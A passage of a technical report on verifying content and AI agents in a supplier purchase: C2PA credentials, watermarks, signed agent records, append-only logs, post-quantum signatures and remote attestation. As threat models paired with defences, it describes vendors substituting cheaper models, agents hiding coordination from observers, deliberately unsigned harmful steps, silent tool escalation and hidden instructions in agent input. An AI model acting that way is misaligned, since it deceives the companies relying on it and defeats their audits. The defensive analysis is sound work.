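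Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals together and treating a contradiction as a warning. Their check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. But the test conditions were favorable, because the researchers had embedded the watermark themselves and nobody tried to remove it. They also signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator that required C2PA's trust list would have rejected the manifests regardless of the watermark. The joint check is most useful against someone who gets a trusted tool to sign an AI image but forgets to remove the watermark.

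### How manifests get lost and how to find them again

Manifests are easy to remove. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the manifest, and some social media sites strip such data from every upload. C2PA offers no protection against complete removal. If the supplier's genuine photo loses its manifest, a validator can't distinguish it from a photo that never had credentials.

Platforms also differ in what they show. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted an AI-generated image with content credentials on several of them. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically, and clicking it opened the details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the user chose to declare the content, which a forger would not do. The comparison covers only the display, so a label does not mean that a downloaded copy includes the manifest.

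There are two ways to recover a lost manifest, and both require a stored copy. One is a watermark that carries an identification number. Software decodes the number and uses it to look up the manifest in a database. The watermark survives a screenshot and moderate compression because it is in the pixels.

Pixel Seal, the watermark that Nemecek and colleagues used, hides 256 bits in an image. They counted the watermark as present if software recovered at least 75% of the bits correctly. If every bit read from an unmarked image were as random as a coin toss, about half would match, and the chance of at least 75% matching would be less than one in a quadrillion. Deliberate removal is a bigger problem than accidental matches. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

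The other way is a fingerprint, also called a soft hash, which software computes from the photo's coarse features without hiding anything in the image. A simple method shrinks the photo to 8 by 8 squares and records whether each is brighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint changes little or not at all after a small edit, so software can search a database for close matches. This tolerance also makes it unsafe as proof. If someone retouches a hairline crack in a housing, the 64 bits probably stay the same. Two unrelated photos can also share a fingerprint.

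### Sixty combinations and two routes

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator can conclude about a file that was protected with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed that a secure cloud service had created and signed the file, and that its databases linked each watermark and fingerprint to a stored manifest. Each check can succeed, fail or be unavailable for various reasons, and they listed 60 combinations of results.

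| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does | 4 | High |
| Only the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 8 | Low; a person should look |
| The file seems to have changed since the signing | 10 | Low |
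| The checks reach no conclusion | 22 | Low or none |

Only 20 combinations give high confidence, in two ways, both of which require a matching C2PA hash. A watermark alone is never enough, because someone could have copied it from a genuine photo into a fake. The watermark would then lead to the genuine photo's manifest, but the hash in that manifest would not match the fake.

The third row looks too cautious, since a matching hash identifies the file regardless of how the validator found the manifest. Low-confidence results will make up a far larger share of real results than of the 60 combinations, because the combinations are not equally likely. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance until more companies adopt C2PA.

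The watermark route also requires an exact match, so it works only if the photo has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a platform has also compressed the photo, every byte may differ and the hash won't match, even though the picture looks the same. The watermark then suggests which original the photo came from, but it can't show whether someone has retouched the housing since.

The supplier's photo doesn't fully meet the starting conditions either, because it came from a camera, not a cloud service. Young and colleagues say that conventional offline cameras can't provide high confidence, and they recommend secure hardware inside the device. A matching hash shows that the photo hasn't changed since the camera signed it, but a camera can sign something false, as the Nikon case showed.

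### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes a real photo look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. Suppose the sensors arrive with cracked housings and the buyer publishes a photo of the damage. A dishonest supplier opens that photo in an AI editor, removes a speck of dust and posts the result. The editor adds an accurate manifest that records the use of AI, but if a platform reduces the manifest to an "AI" label, the cracks look invented.

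Young and colleagues propose showing viewers a thumbnail of the original image and where it was edited, so they could see that AI changed a corner of the table and not the housings. They also suggest that photographers might one day deposit their manifests in a shared store, so that anyone could find the original with its earlier date.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. C2PA's rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels would cover about 1.3% of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo, but that area could contain the speck of dust or the only crack in the picture. A validator has to compare the edited area with what the photo is meant to prove.

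In the opposite attack, a forger generates a photo of sensors that don't exist, removes its manifest and watermark, and signs it with a key stolen from a real device. The new manifest records the picture as taken by a camera. Young and colleagues would counter this by promptly updating the lists of trusted signers once someone reports a theft, and by using certificates that reveal which devices are weakly protected. The first remedy helps only if validators check for revocation, which C2PA doesn't require. If the device had a high security level, neither remedy helps until someone notices the theft.

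### Privacy and the signer's identity

A manifest might contain the photographer's name, the location of a workshop, or a prompt that mentions a customer. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) examines how the format connects to identity systems, digital wallets and outside metadata databases. These databases can keep a record after the owner deletes the file.

C2PA protects privacy mainly by certifying products instead of people. People who want to be named can use an optional extension, the identity assertion. A later manifest can also remove an assertion from an earlier one, as long as it declares the removal. It may not remove the hard binding or the list of actions, so a supplier could remove the photographer's name but not the record of an AI edit. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest protecting details such as location with additional signatures, instead of leaving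 them in excluded parts of the file, which anyone can alter.

This conflict is less serious in trade between companies. The buyer needs to know which company is responsible for the offer and can identify it from the company's signature on the offer, so the photographer can stay anonymous.

### What a software agent can do with credentials

A person scrolling past a photo sees at most an icon, which they rarely click, but a buyer's agent can read every manifest in the file each time. It can require a minimum security level, check the revocation status, compare the manifest with a watermark, and reject a photo if an AI edit affects the part showing the product. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, since people may trust weaker ones too much. An agent can respond to weaker results by asking the supplier further questions.

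Agents can also avoid much of the stripping problem. The supplier's agent can send the original file directly, with every byte intact, which is the simplest way to get a matching hash. If the photo arrives without its manifest, the buyer's agent can ask for the original again. Recovery through a watermark is harder for a stranger's agent, because it needs access to the decoder and the manifest database. As with detectors, owners have reason to restrict that access, since unrestricted queries help an attacker remove or forge the watermark.

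A more basic limit is that many images have no credentials. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels and 38% had adequate watermarking. A buyer that refused every photo without credentials would turn away many honest suppliers.

The biggest gap for agents is plain text, which makes up most of what they exchange. Version 2.3 of C2PA added a way to embed manifests in unstructured text, but it suits finished documents better than conversation. The hard binding matches only the exact text that was signed, so when an agent summarises an inspection report, translates it or copies two sentences into a message, the old manifest doesn't cover the new text. Content credentials also describe files rather than messages to a specific recipient, such as a price offer or an instruction to pay. A manifest has no place for a buyer's nonce, so it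 can't show that the supplier's agent wrote an offer in answer to a particular request.

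## Signed messages and records in a chain of agents

An agent can sign a short text, structured data or a tool request the same way as the price offer. It still has to decide what the signed text must contain. When several agents work on one purchase, each signature also has to link to the previous one.

### What the signature has to cover

For plain text, both sides only need to agree on a character encoding. Structured data, like the price offer, needs a standard form. A tool call is also structured data, containing the tool's name and the values to use, such as "place order" with 500 units at $48,193. The signature should also cover a hash of the tool's description. Otherwise someone could change what "place order" does after the agent signs the call.

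Each field in the signed text prevents a different kind of misuse.

| Field | What could happen if the signature didn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Sender | If a supplier uses one key for several agents, nobody can tell which of them made the offer |
| Recipient | A broker passes off a price meant for itself as an offer to the buyer |
| Time | An old message that nobody had requested, such as a price alert, looks current |
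| Request identifier | The supplier's "yes" to a small order serves as its "yes" to a large one |
| Hash of the input | An agent later claims that it worked from a different report |
| Output, or its hash | Someone on the channel changes the answer |

A signed offer needs to name its recipient even if the buyer uses a nonce. Suppose the buyer asks a dishonest broker for an offer, and the broker copies the buyer's nonce into its own request to the supplier. The supplier replies with a signed trade price of $41,000, which the broker forwards to the buyer. The signature is valid and the nonce matches, but the supplier never offered the buyer that price. If the signed text names the broker as the recipient, the buyer's agent can reject the offer.

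The time and request identifier in an order together prevent the supplier's agent from accepting the same order twice. The agent might accept an order only within five minutes of the time written in it, and store every identifier it sees during that period. It would then reject a copy that arrives after two minutes because it has already seen the identifier, and a copy that arrives after six minutes because the order is too old.

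The signed text should also state what kind of message it is, so that the recipient can reliably tell an order from a signed summary that happens to contain the words "order 500 sensors".

### Three agents, three records

Suppose the manufacturer divides the purchase among three agents. A reading agent extracts the measurements from the inspection report. A summarising agent, run by a software vendor, turns them into a short assessment. An ordering agent then decides whether to buy. Each agent signs a record of its step, shown here with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

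| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Reading agent | Summarising agent | Ordering agent |
| Recipient | Summarising agent | Ordering agent | Supplier's agent |
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:19 | 10:02:40 |
| Request | 7731 | 7731 | 7731 |
| Hash of input | a31f (report) | 7c02 (measurements) | e94b (assessment) |
| Hash of output | 7c02 (measurements) | e94b (assessment) | 15d8 (order) |
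| Hash of previous record | none | 5b6e | c870 |

The value 5b6e is the hash of the whole of record 1, including its signature, and c870 is the hash of record 2.

A month later the sensors leak, and the manufacturer hires an auditor, who checks the three signatures, hashes records 1 and 2 and compares the results with 5b6e and c870, and confirms that each agent's output is the next agent's input. The auditor then asks for the report, measurements, assessment and order, and hashes them too. If everything matches, the auditor can read the files to see where the mistake arose. If the measurements include two failed leak tests but the assessment says that every unit passed, the summarising agent made the error.

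The vendor can't cover this up by replacing record 2 with a better one. The new record would have a different hash, and the vendor would need the ordering agent's key to sign a new record 3 that contains that hash.

The links also prove the order of events, because nobody can include the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet. The clock times are only claims by each signer. The auditor can't tell whether the report was true, or whether an agent received other inputs that it left out of its record.

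Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes a ledger in which sender and recipient both sign each record, so that a recipient can't later deny what it received. Zhou contrasts it with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what software does. Anyone with access to the storage can change, delete or reorder its logs without leaving a trace, and the logs contain the full text of every exchange.

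Zhou's ledger contains only hashes, so companies can share it without revealing their documents. They must still keep the documents, because a hash can be used to check a document but not to recover it. Short texts can also be guessed from their hashes. If an agent's output was either "pass" or "fail", anyone who sees the record can hash both words and compare. Zhou's formula, a plain SHA-256 hash of the content, doesn't prevent this. The agent can do so by adding a random number to the text before hashing and disclosing the number only to the auditor.

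### Hash trees and append-only logs

If someone removes the last three of 100 records in a chain, the other 97 still fit together, and only a person who kept the latest hash would notice. An auditor also has to go through the whole chain to check one record. A log built on a hash tree solves both problems.

In a log with eight records, the operator hashes each record, giving h1 to h8. It then joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving h12, h34, h56 and h78. Repeating this gives h1234 and h5678, and then a single root hash for the whole log, which changes if any record changes.

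To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root, record 3 is in the log. A proof takes three hashes for a log of eight records and 20 for a log of a million, because doubling the log adds one level to the tree.

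A log is append-only if its operator can add records but can't change or remove old ones. Suppose the log had four records yesterday, so its root was h1234. Today it has eight, and the operator sends h5678. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can combine it with h5678 and should get today's root. If the operator had altered record 2 overnight, it could not find any hash that combines with the old root to produce the new one.

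The operator can still try to keep two versions of the log. It might show the buyer eight records, including the laboratory's withdrawal of the inspection report, and show the auditor eight records with something else in that place. Each version passes every check on its own. But the operator signs each root together with the number of records, so if the buyer and the auditor compare what they received, they will find two different signed roots for the same number of records. Any third party can verify this evidence of cheating. If the two versions differ in length, the buyer and the auditor can ask for the hashes that connect the shorter log to the longer one, and the operator won't be able to supply them.

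This protection depends on somebody making the comparison. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, relies on independent monitors to do it. Zhou's design uses a single central ledger, run for example by the company that deploys the agents, and assumes its operator doesn't omit or reorder records. That assumption is reasonable inside one company, but a buyer can't make it about a stranger. For such cases Zhou suggests using public logs with monitors, requiring a group of operators to agree on each new record, or regularly publishing the root on a blockchain. None of these methods can reveal a record that nobody submitted.

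### A draft standard for agent conversations

Agents from different vendors can only check each other's records if they write them in a common format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines a format that covers messages, tool calls and their results, system events and, where available, the model's reasoning. Each entry can point to the one it followed from. Whoever makes the recording signs it and can submit it to an append-only log.

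Birkholz and colleagues derived the contents of the records from eleven kinds of requirement that recur in laws and industry rules. They recommend keeping the records for at least 12 months, while the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

Birkholz and colleagues' first goal is assurance that a recording matches the conversation that took place, which a signature alone can't give. The format puts one signature around the whole record. If the supplier's operator makes and signs the recording, the buyer knows what the supplier recorded, but the supplier could have left out a message before signing. Birkholz and colleagues therefore also plan for evidence from the recording machine about how it made the record. The buyer could also keep its own recording and compare the two.

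The proposal is a draft, not a standard. Birkholz and colleagues published the first version in February 2026, and it expired on August 29. The IETF treats such drafts as work in progress that can be replaced at any time, so a company that adopts the format now may have to change its software later.

### A signed summary can still be wrong

Signed records work best when agents pass things on unchanged, but in the sensor purchase the summarising agent writes a new assessment. Suppose the report lists 498 units that passed and two that leaked, and the assessment reads "The batch passed inspection." The agent signs it, the hashes match, and every check succeeds. The signature proves which agent wrote the assessment and which measurements that agent received, but not that the assessment reflects them accurately.

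Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list provenance among the open research problems in multi-agent security. A summary needs semantic provenance, a record of where each statement's meaning came from that still holds after rewording. The summarising agent could link each sentence to the passages that support it, such as a line in the laboratory's signed report.

Checking such a pointer takes two steps. First, a program can confirm by exact match that the passage is in the signed report. Then somebody must judge whether the passage supports the sentence, which is again a form of detection, with false alarms and misses. This is easier than looking for fakes in general, because the checker has both texts and a narrow question to answer. But pointers don't reveal omissions. A summary that leaves out the two leaking units can still have a perfect pointer for every sentence it contains.

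The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by not summarising the most important results. The laboratory could sign the number of failed tests separately, and every agent would pass it on unchanged with the laboratory's signature. The ordering agent could refuse to buy unless that number is present and equals zero. For other details, it can request the full report and check that the report's hash matches the one in record 1, a31f.

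### From chains to graphs

In most purchases, some steps depend on several earlier records. The ordering agent also needs the price offer and a budget, so its record should contain the hashes of all the records it used. The records form a provenance graph, in which each file, message or action is a point and arrows lead from each input to whatever an agent made from it.

If an order turns out to be wrong, the auditor follows the arrows back to its sources. If the laboratory withdraws its report, the manufacturer follows the arrows forward to find every assessment and order that relied on it. The graph can also show that evidence is weaker than it looks. If three agents recommend the supplier but their arrows all lead back to one inspection report, the buyer has only one source.

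An arrow shows that an agent listed an input, not that the input influenced the result. An agent could list a respected report that it ignored, or leave out an advertisement that persuaded it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also warn that agents can hide coordination in their messages so well that an observer who sees every message can't distinguish it from harmless conversation. Even a complete log of the messages would not reveal such coordination.

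### Agents that gain new tools

An agent's capabilities may change after it receives its certificate. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation. For example, a purchasing agent might receive a certificate when it can only read reports and draft orders. If it then installs a payment tool, the certificate remains valid in most systems.

Zhou addresses this by putting a hash of the agent's tool list in the certificate. The list gives each tool's name, version, permissions and code hash. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, the checking software recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the new hash differs from the one in the certificate, the software refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list. Ordinary conversation doesn't affect the hash, so the agent can receive new instructions without needing a new certificate.

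The check is weaker for closed-source tools because only their public description can be hashed, so a provider could change what a tool does without changing the hash. Companies may also not want to show their agents' tools to a trading partner. Zhou tested a kind of signature that lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid and meets certain conditions while hiding its other details. Verifying this signature took 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1.

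### When one link is missing

Zhou also considers a chain in which nobody can check that an agent in the middle ran the model it claims to run. Such a check might use special hardware, or repeat the model's work and compare the answers. Under the chain verifiability theorem, one uncheckable agent makes it impossible to verify that any later agent's output results from a legitimate computation, even if each later agent passes its own check.

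If the summarising agent can't be checked, it may have run a different model and produced a false assessment. A check on the ordering agent can then confirm only that it correctly processed the assessment it received. The same applies to each later agent in the chain.

The theorem applies only to agents that depend entirely on the one before, and it doesn't imply that the later outputs are wrong. An ordering agent that reads the original report doesn't have to rely on the uncheckable summary. Zhou proposes restoring trust after steps that can't be checked with a human review, hardware evidence or a second run of the step. Zhou also proposes keeping models at the ends of chains if their answers are hard to reproduce.

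A missing record between two agents has a similar effect, because an auditor can't trace anything after it back to the start. If each of five agents independently signs its record 90% of the time, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of chains will be complete. With 20 agents, the share falls to 12%. For 90% of five-agent chains to be complete, each agent would have to sign about 98% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. If outages of a shared log server caused all the gaps, the gaps would fall on the same chains, and up to 90% of chains could be complete. A dishonest agent can also create gaps deliberately, by signing every harmless step and leaving the harmful one unsigned. The ordering agent should therefore stop when a record is missing and ask for it before buying.

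Signing everything takes little time compared with running the models. In Zhou's test, five agents made seven tool calls per run, and a run took about 60 seconds. The certificates, checks and signed records added about 10 milliseconds, or less than 0.02%, mostly for writing to the ledger. With 20 agents and stand-in tools, they added 30 milliseconds. Each record took up about 250 bytes.

The system caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an added tool, a swapped model and an altered ledger, but Zhou designed both the attacks and the checks. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.3%. The ledger helps an auditor find where instructions hidden in an agent's input entered, but it doesn't stop the agent from following them.

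### Replacing the signature scheme

All of these records depend on signatures that nobody can forge, but common schemes such as RSA and Ed25519 will have to be replaced because a large quantum computer could break them. Zhou's tests used Ed25519. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. One such signature would be nearly ten times the size of one of Zhou's whole records.

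According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), US federal agencies must move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum schemes by 2031. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow the quantum-vulnerable schemes altogether after 2035.

AI has made both the old and the new schemes look less certain. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in schemes they have not named. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a programming error wouldn't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, starting with the critical ones.

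The post-quantum standards don't share those weaknesses, but a few days earlier Anthropic had separately published a quantum attack on some lattice problems of the kind that ML-DSA relies on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, estimates that using the attack against ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is impractical and much worse than known attacks. The group expects the attack to improve, though, and it isn't clear whether improvements will ever threaten the standard. After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to switch to them faster.

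The review group also advises combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. In its December 2 advisory, the US National Security Agency similarly treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

Every signed message between agents should name its signature scheme, and every relying party should keep its own list of schemes it accepts. When a scheme fails, the relying party removes it from the list. It should never accept a scheme just because the message names it, since a forger would name the weakest one. An agent can also sign each message twice, for example with Ed25519 and ML-DSA. A forger then has to break both schemes, but only if the relying party requires both signatures to be valid.

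An append-only log also makes it much harder for a forger who has broken an old signature scheme to backdate an inspection report. If people kept the log's root from 2026, the forger can't add a report to that year's records without changing the root, which would then no longer match their copies. The log's operator can also sign the old root again with a newer scheme, and that one signature covers every record beneath it. This works as long as the hash function remains secure.

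## Remote attestation: hardware evidence of which model is running

A signature shows which key signed a message, but not which model wrote it. Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, and the contract promises a model with 70 billion parameters. The vendor could save money by running a smaller one. Serving answers from a different model than the one claimed is called model substitution. The vendor's agent can name the promised model in every message it signs, but the manufacturer still has to trust the vendor that the name is correct.

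Remote attestation gives the manufacturer signed evidence from the machine of what software it is running. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report which program is running. Two common kinds, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that an administrator of the host machine can't read it.

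Companies mostly use TEEs to keep data secret from cloud providers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% had the technology in production and 57% were testing it. The manufacturer can use the same hardware to find out what the vendor runs.

### Who does what

The IETF, the internet standards body, defines the roles in RFC 9334, which *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the vendor's server. The relying party is the manufacturer, which has to decide whether to give the agent a budget. The verifier is a program or service that examines the evidence for the manufacturer.

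The verifier needs someone to supply reference values, which are the measurements that the expected software should produce. It also needs endorsements, in which the chip maker vouches for the keys in its processors. One company can fill several of these roles. The manufacturer might run the verifier itself, or the vendor might send its evidence to an outside verifier and show the manufacturer the signed result.

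### How a processor measures software

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, taken before the software runs. The processor collects measurements in a register, a small store that programs can add to but can't set to a value of their choice. For each new component, the register changes by this rule:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The table shows how the register changes as the vendor's virtual machine starts, using invented hashes shortened to four characters.

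| Component | Hash of the component | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0000 |
| Firmware | 91c4 | 2be7 |
| Operating system | 07da | d650 |
| Agent program | c3f8 | 6a19 |

Each register value depends on everything loaded before it, so if the vendor alters the operating system, the last two values change. The firmware hashes the altered system before starting it, so the change is measured before the system can interfere. Once running, the system can add more entries, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find one that brings the register to exactly 6a19. Only the hardware is beneath the firmware, so the hardware has to take the first measurement.

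The final value shows that something has changed, but not which component, so machines can also send the list of component hashes. The verifier recomputes the register from the list, and if the result matches the signed value, it can search the list for the component it doesn't recognise.

### One exchange

Before it hands over a budget, the manufacturer checks the vendor's agent as follows:

1. The manufacturer's software sends a fresh nonce, as it would when requesting a signed offer.
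2. The agent program created a key pair inside the TEE when it started. It now hashes the nonce together with its public key and passes the result to the processor.
3. The processor puts this hash and the register into an attestation report, which the machine signs with an attestation key. On Intel TDX, a separate Intel program on the same machine holds that key.
4. The vendor's server returns the attestation report, the agent's public key and the certificates.
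5. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the attestation key to the chip maker, checks that nobody has revoked a certificate, and tests the signature.
6. It compares the register with the reference value.
7. It hashes the nonce and the public key itself, and compares the result with the hash in the attestation report.

If everything matches, the manufacturer accepts only messages signed with the agent's private key, which never leaves the TEE. The manufacturer doesn't need a new attestation report for every message. An organisation can also issue a short-lived workload certificate for the key, so other parties don't have to repeat the check.

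These measurements cover what the machine loaded at startup, not everything that happened afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running virtual machine and read its data without changing the startup measurements. Their system, EnclaveX, adds an operating system component that hashes the AI program as it runs. A separate service gives decryption keys only to a program with the expected hash.

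### Passing off another machine's report

If the attestation report contained only the nonce and the register, without the public key, the vendor could cheat with genuine hardware. It could set up one server with a TEE and the promised model, and run its customers' agents on cheap servers with a small model. When the manufacturer's nonce reached a cheap server, that server would forward it to the one with the TEE, get back a valid attestation report, and pass it on. The signature, nonce and register would all be correct, but the manufacturer would be dealing with the small model.

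Including the key ties the report to one public key, and the matching private key exists only inside the honest server, so the cheap server can't sign messages with it. If the cheap server sends its own public key instead, the hash in the seventh step doesn't match. It could still forward every request to the honest server, but then the promised model would be answering them.

This protection depends on how the agent program uses its key. If the honest server signed any text another machine sent it, the cheap server could get its own answers signed. The verifier should therefore accept only a program known to sign nothing but its own model's output.

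### Including the GPU

Large models run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, so evidence about the CPU alone isn't enough. NVIDIA introduced TEEs for its GPUs with the Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and extended them in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300).

Schambach and colleagues describe how a program in the protected virtual machine checks a Hopper GPU. The program sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns an attestation report. The GPU signs the report with a key created at startup, which is certified by an identity key built into the chip. The program verifies the certificate chain back to NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA's server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements in the report. The CPU and GPU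 also set up a shared encryption key, because the machine's owner could tap the connection between them.

Models too large for one GPU raise a further problem, because the GPUs have to exchange data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between H100s are unprotected, so a protected workload must send this data through the CPU instead. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links. But Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that on a B300 server whose eight GPUs communicate through shared switches, a customer can verify the virtual machine and each GPU, but not the software that programs the switches or the routes the data takes, both of which the machine's owner still controls.

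### From the GPU to the weights

None of these measurements identifies the model. The weights, the learned numbers that distinguish one AI model from another, arrive as a large data file. The measured agent program has to hash this file itself and put the result into the attestation report. It should copy the file into protected memory before hashing it, because otherwise the machine's owner could supply the right file for hashing and a different one for loading.

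The verifier then needs to know the right hash. The developer of an open model can publish it, but the manufacturer has to be sure that the published value came from the developer, who can prove this by signing the model file. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) combine the two methods in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*. The agent's software checks the developer's signature before it loads a model, and the verifier looks up the hash in a trusted catalogue. Messous, Morand and Liu recommend hashing the stored file rather than the numbers in memory, which different programs may arrange differently.

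A hash can also identify a model whose developer publishes the hash but keeps the weights private. Unlike a short text, the weights are far too long for anyone to guess from their hash. The manufacturer can confirm that it gets the same model every day, or the model an independent laboratory tested, without learning anything else about the weights.

The hash changes with quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and with fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples. So the developer has to publish a hash for every version. A vendor that fine-tunes a model has to show separately how its version relates to the original.

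Hashing a large model can take a minute or more, which is acceptable because the server has to do it only once, when it loads the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 GB, and hashing it at an assumed 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. Simple software may be slower. In one test described below, hashing a 15 GB model took about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, 140 GB would take a little over four minutes. To reduce the time, the developer could replace the single hash of the file with the root of a hash tree over pieces of it, so that many processor cores could hash pieces at once.

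### Attesting what somebody did with a model

The manufacturer can't tell from the hash of the weights what the model was asked or how it was made. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests such facts on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. Its attestation report covers an operation's name, hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a challenge that serves as the nonce.

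For a single answer, the inputs are the prompt, the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and the output is the answer. For a longer conversation, the report also covers the earlier prompts and answers. The manufacturer could then check which model wrote an assessment of the inspection report, and from which prompt.

PAL\*M can also attest fine-tuning. The report links the hash of the original model to the hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. The vendor can combine this report with the one for an answer to show that the answer came from a fine-tuned version of a named open model. When PAL\*M attests a test, the report links the model to the test questions and the score. The developer of a secret model could use this to prove the model's score without revealing the weights.

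Training data is harder to hash than a model. It may be too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. A normal hash of the records would depend on that order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record *d* with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

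Multiplication gives the same result in any order. The position numbers stop the machine's owner from swapping records. If the program asks for record 3 and the disk returns record 7, the product contains h(d₇ ‖ 3) instead of h(d₃ ‖ 3), and *M* no longer matches.

Producing the CPU and GPU evidence took about a second in most tests, and hashing accounted for most of the other added time. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 15 GB model, attesting a single prompt increased the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 prompts, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds because the system hashed the model once. A server that keeps its model loaded could spread the hashing time over many more prompts.

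For operations on data, the slowdown depends on how much other work each record needs. Training GPT-2, a small early language model, took 425 minutes instead of 401 when the data stayed on disk. Computing a simple statistic over a dataset took 577 minutes instead of 332.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. That analysis assumes sound hardware and excludes physical attacks.

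### A draft format for agents

Verifiers can handle agents from different vendors more easily if the evidence has a common format. Messous and colleagues propose one to the IETF, based on its existing standard for attestation evidence. Their format has fields for a model's name and hash, its training dataset, its owner, how long the agent keeps data, which services it may call, and the software it depends on.

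One piece of evidence can contain others. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might use a language model to negotiate and an image model to inspect photos. The evidence for the server would contain the evidence for the agent, which would contain an entry for each model. Different parties can sign the layers, such as the platform's owner, the agent's operator and the models' developers. A lead verifier checks the outermost layer and sends the others to specialised verifiers. If one layer fails, the verifier must reject everything, unless the manufacturer's policy explicitly allows exceptions.

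Some fields deserve more trust than others. The program beneath the agent can compute the hash of the weights itself. But no processor can check after training which data somebody used, or whether the operator will delete the manufacturer's messages within 24 hours, as the data retention field may state. For these fields, the evidence shows only that somebody signed the statement.

Using the format also means losing some privacy. Messous and colleagues warn that the training region, privacy settings and list of permitted services may together identify a private model even when the operator has hidden its name. The proposal is still a draft, and its February 2026 version expired on August 27.

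### How much slower protected GPUs are

Protected mode hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the lost time comes from the connection to the CPU, because software has to encrypt everything that crosses it. The transfer speed from CPU to GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second, and even tiny transfers had a fixed delay.

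This matters because a language model generates text in many small steps, and the CPU sends the GPU a series of short commands in each step. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that every command took about 12 microseconds longer on a B200. In one test, the server sent about 185 commands per step, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, making it about 50% longer. The delay matters less when the server handles many requests at once, and bundling the commands can remove most of it.

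Slowdowns also vary widely on the older Hopper GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues measured small losses on an H100, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger ones with other models and server software. The table compares protected with normal operation. Throughput is the amount of text the server produces per second.

| GPU | Model and workload | Slowdown | Measured by |
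|---|---|---|---|
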